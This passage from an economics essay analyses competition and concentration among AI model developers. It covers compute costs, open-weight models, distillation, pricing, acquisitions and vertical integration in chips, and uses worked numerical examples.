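Even well-funded developers cannot reach the frontier quickly, because chips and skilled people are scarce. Korinek and Vipra expected computing to remain a bottleneck for several years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.1-fold a year, each would use a growing share of the world's supply, and fewer developers could carry one out at the same time.

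Scarce chips also make it harder for new companies to hire. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments alongside other good researchers, so a new company usually has to hire people away from the leading companies and pay them more. Training more specialists takes years, and the leading companies also attract the people who would otherwise teach them. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

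Even a well-funded developer can stop competing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these companies had realised that rising training costs would leave room for fewer developers. However, a newcomer could still compete if it had a backer willing to spend enough. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, reached third place in a public ranking of models within 17 months.

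Developers have already used much of the good public text for training, and large technology companies own private stores of emails, videos and search records. Websites have also begun to block developers. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A newcomer without much data can now make some by having models generate training material or learn by practising against themselves. This takes still more computing, so data no longer looks like a separate barrier.

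### Learning from users

Markets for digital platforms such as search engines and social networks often started with many firms and came to be dominated by one or two. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to four forces: economies of scale, network effects (a service becomes more useful as other people join), feedback from users' data, and users' reluctance to switch. Foundation models have even stronger economies of scale than platforms because the cost of a leading model rises so fast. Their users are also reluctant to switch. Network effects are weak, since a chatbot becomes hardly any more useful to one person when others use it too.

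The remaining factor is data feedback. A developer with more users sees more questions and corrections, can use them to improve its model, and so may attract still more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright found in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023) that the advantage depends on how much each further batch of data improves the product.

Suppose a model's error rate is $5+5/d$ per cent, where $d$ is the amount of user data it has learned from. The leading developer has 8 units of data, so its model's error rate is 5.6 per cent. A newcomer has 1 unit, so its model's error rate is 10 per cent. A year later both have doubled their data, and the leader still has eight times as much. The leader's error rate has fallen to only 5.3 per cent and the newcomer's to 7.5. The gap has halved because the leader's model had already gained most of the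 improvement available from user data. If instead every doubling cut errors by the same proportion, the leader would keep its relative advantage as long as it had more users.

Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models, which suggests that the feedback loop between user data and better models is fairly weak. Hagiu and Wright also consider learning about a single user, which may matter more. An assistant adapted to one lawyer's files and habits is more useful to that lawyer than an equally capable new one. This makes customers harder to win over, but it helps small developers as well as large ones keep their existing customers.

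### Automated research as a source of lead

AI developers could also benefit from a feedback loop that few other industries have. If one developer has better internal models for programming and research than its rivals, it will build its next model sooner, and that model will speed up work on the one after. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could lead to a large monopoly unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

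Such a loop can widen the gap in capability between two developers without lengthening the delay between them. Suppose both improve at a speed that depends only on how good their current models are, and one is four months behind. The follower reaches each level of capability exactly four months after the leader, however fast they both accelerate. A four-month lead makes the leader's models 26 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The delay itself grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips bought with higher profits, and copying by the follower would shorten it.

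The best recent evidence for acceleration comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

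LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once around March 2026. If so, the company was catching up, which it can do only once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to later training.

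Even a real acceleration would not show that any developer's lead is growing, and comparisons between developers suggest that none is yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. Google's best model had scored 166 in October. A single record is weak evidence of a lasting lead, and Google should not have been able to narrow the gap if one developer were pulling away from the rest.

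Automation also looks less advanced inside the companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. Those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Mantell and Stewart describe a smaller test in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and media work and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. These results make rapid, fully automated research less likely in the near term, though models can speed up researchers without replacing them.

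Some research discoveries mainly benefit developers with a great deal of computing capacity. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. He expects this dependence on scale to slow self-accelerating research only slightly. But it could matter more for concentration, because a small developer that copied the technique would still gain much less from it than a large one.

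### Why several developers coexist

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. High training costs make AI more like a natural monopoly, but this effect weakens as the cost of running the models rises. Suppose training a model costs $5 billion and serving all customers costs $100 billion. One developer would spend $105 billion, and two that each trained a model would spend $110 billion in total, less than 5 per cent more. If serving everyone cost only $5 billion, as it might for ordinary software, a second developer would raise the total by half, from $10 billion to $15 billion.

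Developers seem to spend heavily on running their models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. Anthropic's commitments of $70.7 billion for the year after September 2026 are many times the $3.8 billion extrapolated above for a final training run, though that money covers experiments and new infrastructure as well as serving customers.

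The running cost $c$ cancels out of the entry formula, so high running costs do not directly increase the number of firms that can enter. However, they make it harder for a very large developer to undercut its rivals. Its lower training cost per customer saves it little when most of the price covers computing that its rivals can also buy.

Customers also want different things from a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. No model led in every kind of work, and many customers chose models well below the frontier. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took usage from older versions of Sonnet rather than from competitors. These findings weaken Sutton's mechanism, since an AI developer has less reason to outspend its rivals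 if a better model does not win their customers.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of organisations offering models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers released open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, while the number offering closed models stayed fairly stable. This pattern fits the argument from fixed costs.

Some developers can stay in the market without covering their costs. Google can pay for training with money from its other businesses, and OpenAI has investors who accept losses in the hope of later profits. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's losses were widening in mid-2026, just as Anthropic announced its first profit. The market may therefore be unable to support the present number of developers in the long run. Korinek and Vipra describe how digital platforms lost money for years before most of them failed and the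 few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

### Counting developers and their shares

Three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were at or near the top of the Epoch index in late 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four best models on another index in early September were closed, but the next four were open-weight, and the best open models were about four months behind on average. The industry looks much less concentrated if developers four months behind count as being at the frontier.

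The entry formula gives three firms if yearly sales are $200 billion and each firm has fixed costs of between about $12.5 billion and $22 billion a year. Costs in that range are plausible if they include experiments and researchers' pay as well as the final training run. But this is not a test of the formula, because outsiders do not know the actual costs and Google does not have to cover its costs from AI sales.

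Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Measured against a $200 billion market, Anthropic had about a third and OpenAI about a fifth. Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives second-quarter results of $11.6 billion for Anthropic and about $6.7 billion for OpenAI.

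However, Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $80. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Google's share is even harder to work out because it builds its models into products such as Gmail that people use for other reasons.

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) examines revenue, usage, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of market share, and finds it hard to get comparable data that cover the whole market. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines may use it constantly without paying the developer or appearing in anyone's sales figures.

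Market share also depends on whether it is measured by usage or revenue. Developers measure usage in tokens, which are small pieces of text. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the tokens that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway, a popular service, in August 2026. Demirer and colleagues found such models to be about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If the same price difference held on Vercel, open-weight models would account for only about 11 per cent of spending there. A regulator worried about profits would think closed models dominant, while one worried about people's dependence on particular models might not.

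Competition authorities normally define a market, measure each firm's share of it, and judge whether any firm has market power. Thomas argues that when shares cannot be measured well, these steps merge into a single examination of how competition works and what effects it has. He wants more research, especially surveys, to support that examination. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes indicators that include the entry of new firms, how easily customers switch, and access to essential inputs. These would be a better guide than market share to whether a leading developer could lose its position.

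### A century of rising corporate concentration

AI has been sold for too few years to show where an industry with high fixed costs ends up, but American corporate records go back much further. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to measure the largest companies' share of the economy. From the early 1930s onwards, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1 per cent of corporations rose from 70 to 97 per cent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Concentration rose mainly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mainly afterwards in services and in retail and wholesale trade.

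Historical evidence gives some support to the argument from fixed costs. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that concentration rose most where companies invested more heavily in research and information technology. It also reports that industries with higher fixed operating costs were more concentrated. Industries that became more concentrated tended to grow faster, which fits Sutton's point that a larger market need not make room for more leading firms.

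Trade and antitrust enforcement explain the rise in concentration less well. Manufacturing became more concentrated in the first half of the century, when American trade was not expanding. The researchers found no significant relationship between concentration across the economy and either the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department brought or its antitrust division's budget, though enforcement may still matter in particular markets.

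Technology may not be the only cause of the trend. Large firms can afford more research, so concentration may raise research spending as well as result from it. But the same trend appears in countries with different laws. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found that in the United States and five European countries, the largest 1 per cent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent by the 2010s.

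The records provide less evidence about market power. Kwon and colleagues found no long-term rise in profits as a share of sales. One might expect such a rise if large firms had steadily gained the ability to overcharge. A company can also grow by entering new markets, where it may increase competition.

Ma and colleagues found that the largest 1 per cent of firms by number of employees employed about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century, even as the largest firms' share of sales rose. They suggest that large firms may have grown by automating work, since they can more easily afford the initial cost of the machines.

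## How entrants, rivals and open models spread capability

High training costs limit how many companies can build the world's most capable model, but a rival can compete without building it. It can download a model that another company paid to train, train its own model on a leading model's answers, or sell a slightly worse product at a much lower price. These cheaper routes are the main reason to expect that the profits of AI will not stay with a few developers.

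### Entry and the threat of entry

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that a dominant firm's high profits are usually temporary, because they attract people with better products. New goods and methods can destroy an established firm, so he thought they mattered far more than small price cuts among firms selling the same thing. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as the latest wave of this "creative destruction", but also warns that economies of scale in AI may produce dominant firms.

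William Baumol argued in *Contestable Markets* (1982) that the threat of entry can hold down a firm's prices even when it has no rivals. In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer can enter, undercut the existing firm, recover its money and leave before that firm reacts, so the existing firm has to keep its price near its average cost. Airlines were a favourite example because a company can move an aircraft to another route within days. But economists who studied American fares after deregulation found lower prices where several airlines actually flew, which means the threat of entry lowered fares less than actual entry.

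The threat of entry holds prices down only if a newcomer can recover its costs. Suppose a developer charges $3 for work that costs $2 to supply, and could cut its price to $2 within a month of a rival's arrival. A rival with the same supply cost that charges $2.90 earns 90 cents per sale during that month. If the rival first had to spend an unrecoverable $5 billion training a model, it would need about 5.6 billion sales in the month to break even, so the developer can safely ignore the threat. If it only had to download an open-weight model and set it up on rented chips, at an unrecoverable cost of $9 million, it would need 10 million sales.

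So running open-weight models comes fairly close to Baumol's ideal, while training new frontier models is far from it. Hosting is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

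### Copying a finished model

Imitation usually costs less than discovery. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that copying one cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. An AI developer that follows others knows which approaches worked, avoids paying for those that failed, and can often buy better chips than the leader had.

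Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest form of imitation. The user still pays for computing, but can adapt the model and keep running it even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. But users don't learn how to build the next model by downloading this one. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, examined 16 prominent open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. Users can therefore keep the model they have, but they depend on someone being willing to release a better one.

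Distillation can copy much of a model's ability even when its weights are secret. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would cost $125,000, a tiny fraction of a frontier training budget, but the developer also needs a fairly capable model to start from.

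The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated the method on its own models in early 2025. It prepared about 800,000 examples using its R1 reasoning model and trained smaller models on them. One of the smaller models solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent.

Developers forbid rivals to distil their models but struggle to prevent it. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called enforcement "challenging", because a developer can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have collected a great deal of output. Developers can protect a model better by not releasing it, or by hiding the reasoning behind its answers, because a copier can learn only from the output it can see.

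The sooner copies arrive, the less a leading developer can earn. Suppose a model costs $9 billion to develop and brings in $3 billion a month above its running costs until a cheap equivalent appears, and almost nothing afterwards. The developer makes $3 billion if its lead lasts four months, breaks even if it lasts three, and loses $3 billion if it lasts two. Copying spreads the gains from a model that already exists, but if it became fast enough, investors would have less reason to pay for the next one. Schumpeter accepted temporary monopolies for this reason.

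### When it pays to give a model away

Some companies spread capability for profit. AI models and the computing capacity needed to run them are complements, meaning that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for a job that needs both. If a model developer charges $60, a cloud company can charge at most $40. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100, though competition from other clouds may keep its price well below that. A large cloud company might therefore earn more by building a model and giving it away than by selling it.

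Alibaba releases Qwen's weights and also charges customers to run the models on its cloud, as Xu and colleagues note. Amazon, another large cloud company, released the weights of a model called Ergo in December 2026. Nvidia profits from almost any model that increases demand for its chips. It was among dozens of companies that signed a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell closed models, so commercial interest does not fully explain who signed.

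Meta earns most of its money from advertising. For several years it gave away its Llama models, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. Cheap models meant more software and content for Meta's platforms and made Meta less dependent on other companies' AI. In April 2026, however, Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, through its own applications and a paid service, without releasing the weights. Once Meta had a model to sell, giving it away would have meant more lost revenue. Its reasons may also have included safety or embarrassment at how useful rivals had found Llama, but whatever they were, Llama's users had no right to the next model.

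Xu and colleagues work out when a profit-maximising developer should be open. In their model, a developer sets its fee and its degree of openness, and another company adapts the developer's model for an application. A rival developer appears later. Published tools and information make the first model easier to adapt, which increases sales now, but some of them also make it easier to switch to the rival. The application company also gains experience that is useful only with the first model.

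For example, suppose this experience saves the application company $3 million if it stays, while the published tools would save it $4 million on switching. All else being equal, it leaves. The developer can keep the customer by withholding enough of the tools to cut the saving on switching to $2 million.

Xu and colleagues find that openness first falls and then rises as experience with the model becomes more valuable. When experience matters little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee, and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer can be more open again and lower its fee, because customers who have used the model heavily have reason to stay. Openness in this last case does not show that the developer has given up its hold on customers.

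A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that can no longer expect to keep its customers has less reason to charge a low fee at first, and the higher fee may discourage people from building applications. Xu and colleagues find that the harm can disappear if experience with one model carries over to others. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so the result is a reason to design such laws carefully rather than a strong argument against openness.

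### What newcomers have achieved

Copying and free models disperse power only if newcomers can enter the market, match the leaders and stay independent. Entry is the easiest to demonstrate. In late 2024 DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost under $6 million. Like most such figures, this excluded research and failed experiments. Other Chinese developers followed, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

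These companies have won many users but little revenue. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten that handled the most text on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page. A developer that releases its weights lets other companies run the model and collect the fees, so a successful open model can lower prices across the market while earning its developer little.

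Other closed start-ups have not taken much of the revenue either. The Information analysed 34 AI start-ups with combined annual revenue of almost $80 billion, according to The Decoder. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 per cent of it, leaving about $9 billion for the other 32. The analysis excludes Google and other large companies, so it overstates the two leaders' share of the whole industry, but it is a fair comparison among start-ups.

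### How far behind the copies are

The best open-weight models match the capability of closed ones within a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each major open model and the day that open model came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

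A lag measured in this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The figures go up and down, with no clear sign that the gap is closing for good. As Raschka notes, developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the figures understate the leaders' advantage.

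Mozilla finds a similar lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. With closed models' task length doubling every 5.5 months, the lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74$$

Mozilla also estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast seems unreliable, because a developer can catch up quickly by copying a leader but has to find another way to overtake it.

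The gap varies a good deal by type of work. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 came first in a public contest for writing website code. But in a test of professional work marked by experts, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means experts would prefer Claude's work about 63 per cent of the time. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind. Some delay there may be welcome, since anyone who downloads a model can use it for attacks. Anthropic calls open-weight models a public good only where they lack dangerous capabilities.

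Even an inferior model limits what the leader can charge. Suppose a completed job is worth $100 to a customer, and a closed model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With no alternative, the developer could charge up to $90 an attempt. If an open model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs $3 an attempt, the customer expects to gain $77 from using it, so the closed developer can charge no more than $13. On a harder job worth the same amount, the closed model might still succeed 90 per cent of the time but the open model only 40 per cent. The customer then expects to gain $37 from the open model, and the closed developer can charge up to $53. An open model that trails by a few months can therefore remove most of the leader's market power over routine work, while the leader keeps considerable power over the hardest work.

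### What falling prices show

Users have gained a lot from falling prices. By Mozilla's count, the cheapest list price for a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in early 2023, fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or almost threefold a year. A small company in 2026 could buy for a few dollars what only well-funded companies could use on a large scale three years earlier.

The fall in price alone does not show that developers lack market power, because costs have fallen too, through better chips and smaller, more efficient models. A monopolist that always sets its price 50 per cent above marginal cost will also cut its price 60-fold if that cost falls 60-fold, and it will keep its full percentage markup. The price of a fixed level of capability also does not show what developers charge for their newest models.

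Anthropic's accounts give more direct evidence of competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced growth by about a tenth. A company with no serious rivals might also cut prices to attract more use, but it would have less need to offer discounts.

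Anthropic was also not earning a monopolist's profits. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, it made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent. But a developer with low profits can still have market power, because it can charge far more than its marginal cost and spend the difference on training.

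Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase by an open-model developer that Mozilla records. Anyone with enough chips could still run the weights DeepSeek had already released, which limits how far such an increase can go and gives users a protection that customers of closed developers lack.

### Switching and changes of leader

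Competition can restrain a leader only if its customers are willing to leave. Switching models can take little technical work, but a company may have spent months building one into its software and security checks. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears within six to 12 months, while the effort of switching remains. It puts the share of business spending on AI programming tools that goes to Anthropic's Claude Code at 54 per cent, and argues that a better rival model would not easily displace it.

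Half of the developers surveyed by Mozilla and the research company SlashData used both open and closed models, which suggests that customers keep their options open. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach everyday use, but only 17 per cent of respondents said the models themselves were not good enough. More mentioned the cost of infrastructure, security and maintenance. A closed developer sells a finished service, so it can keep customers who would be happy with an open model but don't want to run one.

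The largest change of leader so far came in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes this to Claude Code's success and ChatGPT's slower growth. Anthropic's revenue had risen more than 14-fold in a year, from $787 million.

Anthropic's way of counting sales through cloud platforms gives a higher figure than OpenAI's, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. Even if Anthropic had made all its sales through these platforms and they had kept a fifth, it would have been left with about $9.3 billion, well above OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic, founded in 2021, therefore passed OpenAI, the company that had made chatbots famous, which is good evidence that an early lead in customers does not determine who leads the market later.

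OpenAI has also remained competitive. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $70 billion in late November, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If Parekh's estimate is right, OpenAI had narrowed the gap considerably since August. Parekh also gives the two companies' best models the same capability score, 174. The companies do compete, but both were already at the frontier when the lead passed between them. Most of the growth came from new spending, and OpenAI's own revenue roughly tripled in the year to August, as You and Bye report.

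### Whether start-ups stay independent

A start-up that builds a good model may still end up strengthening a larger company. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI continued to exist after their 2024 deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively, but without many of the people who had made them potential rivals. Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made a programming tool, after OpenAI's attempt to buy the company failed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several researchers and paid about $2.4 billion for a licence.

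Such deals can make sense for both sides without any plan to suppress competition. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year alone, but would earn only $3 billion if a newcomer entered and took an equal share of a more competitive market. The developer would pay up to $7 billion a year to keep the newcomer out, and the newcomer would accept anything above $3 billion. If they competed, the two companies would earn $6 billion between them, and the other $4 billion would go to customers. The deal lets the companies share that $4 billion instead.

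This account does not fit every case. Microsoft was trying to build up its own models when it hired Inflection's staff, so the deal may have added a competitor to OpenAI while removing an independent one. Cognition, which makes the Devin programming agent, bought what remained of Windsurf within days of Google's deal and is now one of the few AI start-ups outside the two leaders with revenue above $500 million. The hope of a profitable sale also encourages people to start and invest in companies. But if most successful challengers are sold, the industry can have many entrants and still have few lasting rivals.

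The investor Elad Gil suggested in *AI Market Clarity* that newer developers such as SSI and Thinking Machines might be acquired within a few years if they could not find a new approach or keep raising money. xAI reached the frontier quickly but has since become part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls. A financial crash could speed up this consolidation. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom with the railway boom and warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals. Google could keep funding AI from its advertising profits after investors had lost interest, whereas a developer with large debts might have to sell.

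Independent developers also need computing capacity to run their models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The best-resourced frontier developers, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half. Newcomers can rent capacity, but most of it belongs to a few cloud companies, some of which own stakes in leading developers and sell competing models. Epoch also expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026, which would leave a smaller share for others.

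Chinese developers depend less on American clouds but have fewer advanced chips, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the restrictions, not a lack of money. Releasing a model's weights partly makes up for the chip shortage, since companies abroad can run the model on chips that the developer could not buy. But it doesn't help the developer train its next model, and the foreign companies keep most of the revenue from serving their own customers.

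### Three giants instead of one

Customers are better off with three strong developers than with a monopolist. In Lehr and Restrepo's pricing formula, going from one profit-seeking firm to three cuts the long-run markup from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Customers whom one developer refuses to serve can also go to another, and if a developer lies about its safety record, its two rivals have a motive to expose it.

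But three firms might learn to keep prices high without ever agreeing to. Suppose they split $3 billion a month equally while none undercuts the others. A firm that cut its price could take the full $3 billion for a month, an extra $2 billion, but would then lose its usual $1 billion in every month of the price war that followed. If it expected the war to last more than two months, it would do better to leave its price alone. With ten firms, the war would have to last more than nine months. The discounts of 2026 suggest that developers had not settled into keeping prices high this way, and open-weight models make it harder to do so.

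Rivals can also want the same things from government. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies, which compete for customers, have both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of those models, even if their concern is sincere. Dario Amodei has denied ever advocating a ban on open models.

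Replacing one giant developer with three weakens each developer's power over its customers more than it weakens the developers' power over everyone else. A worker whose employer replaces her with AI gains little from having three companies that could sell the replacement. She may lose her job sooner, because competition makes the AI cheaper. Widely available open models reduce developers' power more than a second or third giant does, because they let people use AI without any developer's continuing consent, but those people still need computing capacity.

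### Gahntz's four markets

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the future shape of the market as unsettled and builds four scenarios from two variables: how interchangeable models become and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications and companies that already reach many customers |
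| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for makers of applications |
| Specialized Frontiers | For general work, but not in specialist fields | Low | Companies with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers and large technology companies |

In the Generic AI scenario, many companies can make the same product, as with medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are as alike as barrels of oil, but few companies can afford to build them. Building a frontier model still takes a great deal of capital, but the evidence from 2026 fits different scenarios for different kinds of work. For routine programming, customers can choose between several models of similar quality, as in Brent Crude AI. For difficult professional work, the leaders' advantage is large enough to resemble Big AI, at least until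 competitors copy their models.

Gahntz argues that only one of four scenarios, Big AI, would justify investors' valuations of frontier developers, which Parekh puts at about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. Investors are evidently betting that a few developers will keep their market power. They may be wrong, and developers' prospects look much weaker in the other three scenarios.

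The industry could remain just as concentrated even if developers became weaker. Gahntz expects a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though in different parts of the supply chain, and expects suppliers of chips and computing capacity to do well in every one. If competition drives the price of AI down to the cost of running it, developers pass most of what customers pay on to those suppliers.

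## Why developers come to own chips, data centres and power supply

A developer that buys its computing from other companies pays their profit margins as well as their costs. It can try to keep those margins through vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production. The motives are usually commercial, and customers sometimes benefit too.

### Avoiding two profit margins

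Suppose one company is the only supplier of computing and another is the only developer of AI models. Each unit of AI needs one unit of computing, which costs the supplier 20 to provide. The developer's only cost is the computing it buys. When it sells $Q$ units, customers pay $P = 100 - Q$ per unit.

If the supplier charges $w$ a unit, the developer earns $(100-Q-w)Q$. This is highest when

$$Q=\frac{100-w}{2}$$

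The supplier can predict this, so it chooses the $w$ that maximises its own profit:

$$(w-20)\,\frac{100-w}{2}$$

The supplier charges the developer 60 per unit. The developer buys 20 units and sells them to customers for 80 each. The supplier makes a profit of 800 and the developer makes 400, for a combined profit of 1,200.

If the two companies merge, the new firm earns $(100-Q-20)Q$, which is highest at 40 units and a price of 60. Its profit is 1,600. Buyers get twice as much AI at a lower price, and their gain (the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay) rises from 200 to 800. Before merging, the developer added its margin to a price that already included the supplier's, and had no reason to care that its high price also reduced the supplier's sales. The economist Joseph Spengler described this problem in 1950.

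A contract can achieve the same result without a merger. The supplier could sell computing at its cost of 20 and charge a fixed fee of 1,000. The developer would then set a price of 60 and keep 600 after paying the fee, so both companies would earn more than before. Integration also adds little profit if several suppliers or several developers already compete hard, because one of the two margins is then small.

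The supplier's margin in AI is large. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8 per cent, so only about $25 of every $100 its customers spent covered the direct cost of the products. Google has used chips of its own design, called TPUs, for about a decade, and Amazon designs a chip called Trainium. In June 2026 OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom in nine months. The chip is designed for running models rather than training them.

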